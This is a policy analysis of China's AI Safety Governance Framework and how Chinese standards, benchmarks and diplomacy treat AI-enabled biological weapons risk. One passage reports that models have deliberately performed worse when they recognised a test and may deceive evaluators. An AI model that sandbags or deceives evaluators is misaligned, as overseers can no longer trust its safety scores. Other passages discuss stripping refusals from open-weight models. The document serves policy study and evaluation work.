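Framework 3.0, which TC260 released at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in September 2026, focuses mainly on AI that can take actions. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that agents can now carry risks from the virtual world into the physical one, which is why TC260 gave agents and robots their own categories. The preface also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, at a speed and in a direction that people may fail to predict or control.

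TC260 calls for work on shared principles for responding to catastrophic AI risks, and for prompt action against risks to human survival. Both phrases would cover engineered disease, but the preface, the governing principles, and the sections on risks inherent in the technology, on agents and on robots do not mention biological weapons.

Whether the framework still contains its passage on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is unconfirmed. In 2024 the passage was among the risks from using AI, in the same section as AI-designed cyber weapons. TC260 has now given cyberattacks their own section, 2.2.3, which begins on page 7 of the Chinese text. The risks from using AI continue until page 12, and the weapons passage, if it remains, would most naturally come in those later pages.

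News coverage doesn't settle whether version 3.0 covers biological weapons. Xinhua's notice of the release says only that TC260 updated its list of risks, without naming any weapons. OhmyNews claims that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, which would normally include biological weapons, but it quotes nothing about them. Such a broad claim is weak evidence that they are covered, and their absence from Xinhua's short notice is even weaker evidence that they are not.

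Several confirmed changes would affect biological risk whatever happened to that passage. TC260 now says explicitly that users might remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. These problems are much more relevant to biological risk than the security flaws addressed by its 2025 countermeasure.

TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety rules. This makes it hard to check a company's claim that it has excluded weapons data or blocked dangerous biological answers, so the public has to trust the company. Open models carry a different risk, since the public has to trust everyone who downloads them.

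TC260 also adds a warning that a model may deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities, and describes cases in which models deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. A low score on a biological test would therefore be weaker evidence of safety. An evaluator would have to check whether the model had deliberately underperformed, for instance by training it further on the subject and comparing its scores before and after.

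TC260's description of cyber risk says AI greatly lowers the technical barrier to cyberattacks, so that an attacker can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. This is the same idea of uplift as in the 2024 passage on non-experts and weapons. TC260 therefore still considers uplift when describing risk, even though it dropped the comparison from its weapons passage in 2025.

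Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped prepare the document, told CCTV News that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology did. This arrangement could support serious biological testing, since outside specialists could check a company's work and add new tasks without waiting for a new standard.

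Officials did not highlight biology as a gap, however. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. A guardrail test could include questions about pathogens, but it could also cover only political and criminal content.

### The documents compared

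The table includes the two 2024 documents as a baseline. "Not confirmed" means it has not been established whether a document contains biological wording.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Biological wording | Biological test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | TC260 technical document | "create biological or chemical weapons" | No |
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | TC260 technical document | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | No |
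| AI Safety Standards System V1.0 | January 2025 | Draft plan | Not confirmed | No; it is a plan for other standards |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | 2025 | Recommended national standard | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | TC260 technical document | "design, manufacture, synthesize and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons", as quoted by China Daily | No |
| Standard on grading AI applications | Call for drafters, September 2025 | None until published | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
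| Amended Cybersecurity Law, AI provision | In force January 2026 | Binding law | None | No |
| Practice guide on AI application security | Draft, January 2026 | Draft technical document | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Standard on AI agents | In preparation, 2026 | Mandatory once in force | None in SESEC's summary | None in SESEC's summary |
| Standard on human-like AI services | In preparation, 2026 | Mandatory once in force | None in SESEC's summary | None in SESEC's summary |
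| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance from TC260 | None in the preface, principles, or sections on inherent risks, agents and robots; otherwise not confirmed | No binding requirement |

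## Tests of biological capability in Chinese models

No confirmed Chinese rule requires developers to measure how much their models could help with a biological weapon, but several organisations have published relevant tests. The most detailed are from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which tested 18 models in mid-2025, eight of them Chinese. All eight Chinese models beat human experts on a quiz about hazardous biology, and seven of them refused at most a third of the prompts in the harder of two refusal tests. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 models belonged in its warning zone. It tested newer models for an update in February 2026 but left out biology, so its biological scores are for models that are now more than a year old.

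### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from TC260's similarly named Framework. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.) The laboratory applied the voluntary framework to real models the same month, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

A red line marks an outcome treated as intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control access to the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. TC260's 2024 Framework had no comparable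 system of lines and zones.

To place the lines, the authors ask where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and which of its abilities would help them. For biology, the laboratory divided possible users into four groups. They range from novices with less than undergraduate knowledge and only home equipment to organisations with hundreds of researchers. It then set out three threat scenarios:

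- AI makes a known biological agent easier to obtain and spread;
- AI helps someone modify an existing agent so that it does more harm;
- AI speeds up the development of a new agent.

TC260's 2024 passage on non-experts best matches the risk of easier access to known agents. The laboratory also warns of lower barriers to "designing, synthesizing, acquiring, and deploying" biological and chemical threats, nearly the same four steps that Framework 1.0 lists.

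The laboratory chose to test expert scientific knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. It relied on hypotheses in a 2024 paper by Rose and colleagues, who expected troubleshooting to give novices significant uplift and better knowledge to give them moderate uplift. The laboratory did not check these hypotheses in a trial with human users.

### Eight Chinese models and the human experts

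The eight Chinese models were all open-weight; two came from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other ten models came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory ran every test with open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, so other groups could repeat most of the work.

Two tests covered troubleshooting. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake, inserted by the test's designers, that would make a laboratory procedure fail. A second AI model marks the answers. In ProtocolQA, the model chooses from several options for fixing a procedure. The laboratory also used two tests of knowledge. One was the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiment. The other measured whether a model can predict that a protein is toxic.

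The laboratory also measured refusals on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. HarmfulQA consists of 297 openly dangerous questions that a model should decline. SOSBench has 600 biology prompts that describe misuse in more elaborate and realistic ways, so a model has to recognise the danger.

The table gives results, as percentages, for five of the Chinese models and two American ones. For models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off, it shows the results with reasoning on.

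| | BioLP-Bench, correct | ProtocolQA, correct | WMDP biology, correct | HarmfulQA, refused | SOSBench biology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.6 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 41.4 | 17.8 |
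| Qwen-2.5-72B | 18.2 | 39.8 | 81.3 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 95.6 |

The knowledge scores are the weakest evidence here. All 18 models beat the experts on WMDP, including one with only 7 billion parameters, so the test cannot separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The expert score comes from just two specialists, who worked without outside resources, and is only about 15 points above what anyone can get by always picking the longest answer.

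Troubleshooting tests are more informative, and the Chinese models did less well on them. Only o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts on BioLP-Bench. The best Chinese model, QwQ-32B, found little more than half as many mistakes as the experts. The laboratory put more weight on DeepSeek-R1's ProtocolQA score, which was within about two points of the experts, and concluded that models were quickly approaching expert level. But R1 was far behind the experts on BioLP-Bench, which is supposed to measure much the same skill. R1 probably came closer to the experts on ProtocolQA because choosing a remedy from a list is easier than spotting an unmarked error, but someone with a failed experiment has no such list.

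The Chinese and American models in the table differed most in how often they refused. Open weights alone do not explain this difference, since Meta's four models were also open-weight and refused between 39 and 74 percent of the SOSBench prompts. The laboratory suggested that reasoning might undermine refusals. This was true of Qwen-3-32B, which refused 79 percent of the HarmfulQA questions with reasoning off and 36 percent with it on. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused many more of the SOSBench prompts when it reasoned first, so the effect seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

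Nearly all the models were worse at refusing harmful questions about chemistry. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3 percent of openly harmful chemistry questions and Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3 percent, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 4.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o only 10.4 percent.

### How a score becomes a zone

The laboratory turned these results into "safety scores" and proposed a yellow line for each. The safety score for troubleshooting is a model's average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, and a model crosses the yellow line if its error rate is lower than the experts' 41.3 percent. No model crossed the line. The lowest error rate was o4-mini's, about 45 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's was about 51 percent. The laboratory thought models might already cross the line if testers tried harder to draw out their abilities.

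For hazardous knowledge, the safety score is the average of four percentages: wrong answers on WMDP, wrong answers on the toxicity test, and refusals on each of the two refusal tests. The threshold is 55 percent, the score of a model that matches experts on WMDP, answers 80 percent of toxicity questions correctly and refuses 80 percent of harmful requests. On the published figures, all eight Chinese models score below the threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 40 percent and Qwen-3-32B at about 21 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini also scores below it, at 49 percent, despite a perfect score on HarmfulQA.

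Under this formula, a model that answered every harmful request could score at most 50 percent, even if it got every knowledge question wrong. It would cross the threshold despite having no dangerous knowledge to share. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly but refused every harmful request would also score 50 percent. A developer whose model crosses the threshold therefore can't tell from the score whether to remove knowledge, improve refusals or do nothing. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who strips out a model's refusals automatically pushes it over the threshold, so the score can't distinguish a risky open model from a harmless one.

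The laboratory described these thresholds as preliminary and called for detailed threat modelling before anyone relied on them. It gave no numerical red line for biology, so its statement that no model had crossed a red line rests on judgement rather than a measured margin. It also could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

The laboratory lists several limits that would make the real risk higher than the scores suggest. It did not use the elaborate prompting that a determined attacker might try. It had no access to more hazardous private tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It also left out systems that run biological research on their own or operate specialised biological tools, because no standard tests for these existed. Another limit is that the scores might overstate the risk. Earlier studies had found that models gave people no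 significant advantage over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60 to 75 percent of the WMDP questions.

### The update that left biology out

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updates the laboratory's report. It covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its overall table of dangers still lists biological and chemical risks, with the 2025 descriptions, but it contains no new results on them.

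Liu and colleagues had suitable models for new biology tests. Their list of 13 includes Moonshot's Kimi-K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, none of which had been in the 2025 biology tests. They also gave two good reasons for testing again: models had become much better at reasoning, and open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Both reasons apply to biology at least as much as to persuasion.

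The paper doesn't explain the omission. The 2025 results may be part of the reason, because a quiz that every model had already passed would reveal little about a better one. A more useful repeat would need harder tests or human volunteers, and both cost far more. The omission has some bearing on standards because Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI, co-wrote the paper. If the group wanted a biological test for a national standard, its chair's laboratory could not yet supply recent results.

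### Concordia AI's quarterly monitoring

Concordia AI has kept testing models. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* announced a platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform's first report was for the third quarter of 2025.

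Regular testing by an outsider is useful because developers' assessments of their own models are hard to compare, and a single study like the Shanghai laboratory's goes out of date within months. If Concordia AI runs the same tests every quarter, it can show whether a new DeepSeek model is more capable in biology than the last one, and whether its refusals have improved as well.

The headline finding of Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, is that safeguards against misuse are improving while safety against loss of control is stagnating. "Misuse" presumably covers cyberattacks as well as biology and chemistry, so biological safeguards in particular may not have improved, and the improvement may not extend to Chinese models. The models' underlying abilities could also have become more dangerous even as safeguards improved.

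Concordia AI is also trying to make biological tests more consistent across countries. It and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, have set up a working group of organisations from China, the EU, Britain and the United States that design or run such tests. This could help address the lack of agreed methods, which CAICT identified as a problem for Chinese industry. A standards committee would find it easier to adopt a test that Chinese and foreign specialists had already agreed on.

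### What American evaluators have tested

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, regularly evaluates Chinese models, but its published evaluations have focused mainly on subjects other than biological capability. In 2025, it reported on the performance, cost, security and adoption of DeepSeek's models. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Its 2026 results for Kimi K3 concern the model's ability to exploit software flaws.

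The most relevant of these evaluations is CAISI's (2026) test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. None of its nine benchmarks measures biological or chemical misuse, but two cover natural science. On FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems and research-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology, V4 Pro scored 74 percent, compared with 79 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 72 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5 and 91 for Opus 4.6.

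CAISI's main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. That figure combines five fields, and V4 trailed by much less in science than in cyber skills or abstract reasoning. Policymakers who assume an eight-month lag in biology could therefore be overestimating it.

CAISI also judged V4 similar in overall ability to GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 under the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological and chemical capability, according to a comparison of safety policies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Those safeguards include live monitoring and action against users' accounts, which nobody can impose on people who run V4 on their own computers. V4's similar overall ability is a strong reason to test its ability in biology, though it doesn't prove that the two models are similar there.

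Tests of refusals give a more direct warning. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports results for 52 models, some released in 2026, from 10 major developers. Refusal rates for dangerous biology queries ranged from below 10 percent to almost 100 percent, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. This result is for open-weight models as a group, but it is likely to apply to Chinese models, since CAISI reports that a growing number of Chinese developers are at the global open-weight frontier. It is also consistent with the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 scores, although the two organisations used different prompts, so their percentages are not comparable.

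### What Chinese companies promise and publish

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance published voluntary AI Safety Commitments drafted by CAICT. In July 2025, 18 companies described how they were meeting the commitments under six headings: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the commitments.

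The companies disclosed 43 practices, including the structure of safety teams, baselines for acceptable risk, red-team testing methods and emergency plans. Any of these could cover biology. For example, a company could add a biologist to its safety team or set a baseline for how much its model may help with pathogens. But CAICT's account includes no biological test or score. The commitments are also a form of self-discipline, with no stated penalty for breaking them. CAICT recommends third-party tests and other checks to verify companies' disclosures.

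The alliance's own safety benchmark has also grown, and CAICT says it now draws on more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods. CAICT also says that a 2025 revision reorganised the benchmark into five parts, one of them for frontier risks. Questions about biological weapons would most naturally belong in that part, but CAICT gives no example of one. In July 2025 CAICT also led the release of a China AI Safety Commitments Framework, which adds preventing frontier risks to companies' shared aims.

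The Future of Life Institute checked whether AI companies had published a policy setting out which dangers they test for and what they do about the results. In a comparison from about autumn 2025, it found policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Any of those three may have published one since. A company can also test for biological risks without announcing it, perhaps to avoid advertising what its model can do, but outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company that doesn't test.

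Companies' own results need checking even when they are published. DeepSeek reported that V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI, using some tests that were not public, found a gap of about eight months. DeepSeek had an interest in making V4 look capable, whereas a company testing for biological risk has an interest in a low score, which helps it release its model without extra safeguards.

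### From a test score to a laboratory

None of these tests measures whether a model's answers help people with laboratory work. The most direct evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices do laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

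This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that four people succeeded in one and five in the other. By a standard calculation, the models might have cut a novice's chance of success to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, or nearly tripled it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

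The participants were also novices, so their results are weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills most participants lacked and may need only an occasional correct answer.

Models have improved since the trial as well. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the filters on biological content switched off. The models beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. They also did well on longer tasks that they had to carry out on their own, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the extra knowledge has begun to help people do laboratory work.

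Specialists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work reduces the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, which shows that a determined person can sometimes do without formal training. But making explosives is different from making viruses, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle for most beginners in 2025. Brent and McKelvey's criticism of inadequate benchmarks is more convincing, and SecureBio likewise acknowledges in *2025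 in Review* that its own field still doesn't know how scores translate into real-world risk.

Any of these test results shows only the minimum that an open-weight model can do, because users can keep modifying the model for years as methods improve. DeepSeek-R1's 84.5 percent refusal rate on HarmfulQA was measured on the version that DeepSeek published, so it is very weak evidence of how modified copies would respond.

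A useful test of an open-weight model would copy what a capable attacker might do. The testers would remove the refusals, train the model further on relevant science, give it tools, and then measure how much it helps people with a harmless stand-in task. The Shanghai laboratory took none of these steps in 2025. The developer would also have to finish the test before publishing the model.

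## What Chinese experts and diplomats have said since 2025

Chinese experts who have written on the subject since 2025 mostly accept that AI could help terrorists or other non-state actors with biological weapons. They differ on how much weight to give this risk. Much of their evidence comes from American and British organisations. Chinese diplomats have been less specific. A senior US official has said biological weapons could come up in the new US–China dialogue on AI, but China's reported statements about the dialogue don't mention them.

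### How experts read Framework 2.0

In a Chinese-language commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at Beijing Institute of Technology, describes the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. He writes that it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His two examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour.

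Hong uses stronger language than TC260, which warned in the passage of dangers to peace and security in all regions. Many biological attacks would be terrible but would not threaten humanity's survival. His claim about policy is more modest, because officials can consider a risk without requiring anyone to act on it.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the revision a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Jiang reports that Wang saw its aim as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang wrote mainly about human control over AI, not weapons. The CAC guided the drafting and published his commentary, so his praise is better evidence of how the regulator wants people to read the Framework than of how well it works.

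Hong also argues that Framework 2.0 brings China closer to international practice. The examples Jiang reports are about labelling and tracing AI-generated content, so they don't show that this is true of biological safeguards.

### Whether the Framework is meant for China or for foreigners

Sheehan and Singer ask whether TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreign governments or for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If it was for foreign governments, the weapons passage may be largely diplomatic. If it was for a Chinese audience, the passage is more likely to reflect officials' actual views and to lead to standards.

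The evidence is mixed on whether the Framework is aimed at a foreign or a domestic audience. TC260 says it created the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. It published official English translations of both versions, and the Framework calls for some international cooperation, such as sharing information on AI threats. But TC260 released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China instead presented an initiative on spreading the use of AI. The first version also led to domestic standards.

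Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly domestic, though it also lets China set an example for other countries. The timing supports their conclusion, because China had a better diplomatic occasion a week later and used it for something else. The English translation is weak evidence against it, since a translation takes little effort and is useful even for a document aimed at Chinese companies.

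But their conclusion covers the whole document, and it is less well supported for the weapons passage, which has not led to any confirmed standard. The change from "non-experts" to "extremists or terrorists" also brought the passage closer to China's diplomatic language. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, as Li Qiang quotes it in the Tsinghua University collection on non-state actors, calls for joint efforts to stop terrorists, extremist forces and international crime groups from misusing AI.

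### The Tsinghua collection on non-state actors

Lu, Xiao and colleagues published the collection in March 2026. A month earlier, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Two of the six essays first appeared on Brookings' website. The authors were therefore writing partly for foreigners and had some reason to stress common interests.

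Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, describes what she regards as an international consensus that AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, while CBRN misuse is less likely but would have extremely serious consequences. She gives no figures for how likely it is. A 1-in-100 chance of an attack each year and a 1-in-10,000 chance could both count as low, but they would justify very different precautions.

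Xiao thinks the usual argument over open and closed models is too simple, and that developers should ask which abilities are safe to release. A company might openly release a model with general reasoning or programming skills, but should restrict one that has shown CBRN-related abilities or advanced deception. Before publishing an open-weight model, the company should work with outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity to test how non-experts could misuse it. It could then widen access in stages, or delay publishing the parameters until safety research has matured.

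Xiao's proposal is close to a capability threshold, although it doesn't include a score or name a body that would decide. It would be demanding for Chinese developers, many of whom publish their best models.

Almost all of Xiao's evidence on biology and chemistry is foreign. She cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain, which found that several companies could not rule out that their new models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons. She also cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a paper by Brent and McKelvey, who put questions to three American models from 2024. She does not cite the Shanghai laboratory's tests of eight Chinese models, published eight months earlier.

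Xiao's choice is understandable, since American companies and institutes have published far more on this subject. But a Chinese official could accept everything she says about GPT-4 and still doubt that a Chinese company needs to hold back its model. Xiao herself notes that the international report mostly analyses possible routes to harm and does not describe cases in which non-state actors have caused it.

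Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, writes that language models make dangerous chemical and biological knowledge easier for terrorists to acquire. He cites a British article on terrorism and autonomous weapons for this claim. But his cases are about propaganda, recruitment and planning, and he describes terrorist groups' use of language models so far as scattered and experimental.

Sun nevertheless wants multilateral export controls to cover highly capable models, and he wants governments to hold their own open-source developers responsible for models after release. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes a binding international agreement with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models, drawing on the treaty that protects the ozone layer. These proposals would restrict Chinese companies as well as foreign ones, so not all Chinese experts defend unrestricted open release.

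Qi Haotian of Peking University puts more weight on circumstances than on what a model can do. In his view, an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with weak laboratory oversight, materials obtainable across borders, and practical know-how that spreads online. This is consistent with the 2026 trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. If he is right, governments could reduce the danger by screening DNA orders, even if models kept improving. But such a tool could probably be highly dangerous without all of these conditions, because a trained biologist with a well-run laboratory may already have the materials and the know-how.

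Li Qiang's essay, which relies more on Chinese material than the others do, has no examples of biological misuse. Li lists the Biosecurity Law among the laws that apply to AI, and describes a system that combines government supervision, company responsibility, industry self-regulation and reports from the public. In his examples, Tencent tightened its rules for admitting apps, Douyin used mock attacks to help its model recognise false information, and Xiaohongshu trained its model on specialised data about medicine, finance and children. Li recommends red lines and limits on deploying high-risk models, but he doesn't say what a biological red line would be.

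### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

TC260 groups biological weapons with nuclear weapons and missiles, which invites a comparison with nuclear arms control. Su and Jia (2025), both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that this comparison is misleading for AI in general. Nuclear technology came mainly from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has well-defined dangers, while AI depends much more on open research and has uses in almost every field. They describe nuclear risk as a problem of unequal information, in which regulators know what the danger is but not where it is. With AI, they say, regulators and developers are equally ignorant of what might go wrong.

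They conclude that nuclear-style controls could hold back useful AI and still miss the most serious dangers. They also worry that the nuclear comparison turns every question about AI, including whether to release a model openly, into one of national security.

Su and Jia's argument applies less well to biological misuse than to AI as a whole, because regulators already know what outcome they fear and developers can test models for some of the relevant abilities. Su and Jia are more convincing about remedies, because nobody can account for every copy of a downloaded model the way inspectors can account for uranium.

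Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, agrees that countries can't simply copy the nuclear system, but he wants to keep the goal of non-proliferation and apply it to the most dangerous uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. He suggests that China and the United States could reach a minimum consensus on biological and cyber risks. Su and Jia think AI lacks the clear limits that nuclear rivals could recognise, so they and Zheng disagree partly about whether such a consensus is possible.

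Biology is less prominent in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a July 2026 report from Fudan University. Yao and colleagues (2026) cite three American organisations in warning that AI could help extremists design dangerous pathogens. But their examples of "intolerable" risks that need international red lines are loss of control over highly autonomous systems, errors by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. They may still think that biological misuse belongs on the list, since these are only examples. They also observe that since 2025 governments have put more emphasis on developing AI and relatively less on safety.

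### China's diplomatic texts

China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Yao and colleagues connect it mainly with open innovation, wider access to AI, and reliable technology. Li notes that the plan also calls for a mechanism to share information on threats. It could cover a model that gives dangerous biological advice, but the Chinese standards Li links to this aim are about attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned data and stolen models. Neither Li nor Yao and colleagues mention a provision on biological weapons.

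China has long called for a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. Such verification would mainly cover governments and the facilities they declare. It might discourage a state from using AI in a secret weapons programme, but it would do little to stop a terrorist using a downloaded model, which is closer to the danger TC260 describes.

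### The US–China dialogue on AI

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Zheng, these stalled without substantive progress. Brookings and the Tsinghua centre continued the unofficial talks between experts that they have held since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, discussed shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks.

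Some Americans also wanted the governments to discuss the subject. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called for common ground on keeping AI from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. They cited an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. This result could make the subject awkward for Chinese officials, because strict biological safeguards might most restrict the open models that Chinese companies release.

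*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first session by 24 September as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

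During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's subject only as AI's risks and benefits, and says the next round would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence".

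US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue and called for the UN to play a central role in governing AI, but did not mention weapons. The talks could therefore cover biological misuse, but there is no public confirmation that both sides have put it on the agenda.

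Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers armed forces' use of AI, not terrorists' use of it to make weapons.

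Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists biological weapons among the two countries' shared concerns, but doesn't attribute this to Xi or Trump. It also reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, which makes a binding agreement unlikely while he is in office. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

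Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A serious exchange would probably include biology, because leading American developers already test their models for biological risks.

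## The Framework compared with Chinese biosecurity law and Western frontier-model rules

Chinese biosecurity law controls particular organisms, equipment and activities, and enforces its rules through licences and fines. The Framework shares some of the law's ideas but has no means of enforcing them. Western rules for the most capable AI models go into much more detail about testing, but they mostly let developers decide how much biological ability is too much. Framework 2.0 is the fairest version to compare with either, because version 3.0 has no confirmed passage on biological weapons.

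### Ideas the Framework shares with biosecurity law

TC260 and China's lawmakers both had to deal with material that can help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. The law mainly restricts who may buy listed agents, allowing sales to qualified institutes but not to private individuals. TC260's main remedy is to keep sensitive weapons data out of a model's training, so the model should reveal little of it to any user. This is simpler to run, but it gives vaccine researchers the same reduced model as would-be attackers.

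Both also try to control what happens to a product after it leaves its maker. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) proposes stronger "end-use management of AI", with requirements for specific users and scenarios. An exporter of biological equipment must get a guarantee from the buyer before shipping the goods, and officials can refuse the licence. But an AI provider traces use while its service is running, and the user may already have an answer by then.

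The Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research into three risk tiers, which determine who may do the work and whether they need approval. Framework 2.0 sorts AI risks into five levels. SESEC describes the purpose of TC260's levels as "more targeted safety measures", but reports no measure that applies automatically at a given level. An AI company whose product is graded "major" would have to wait for a standard or a sector regulator to specify what it must do.

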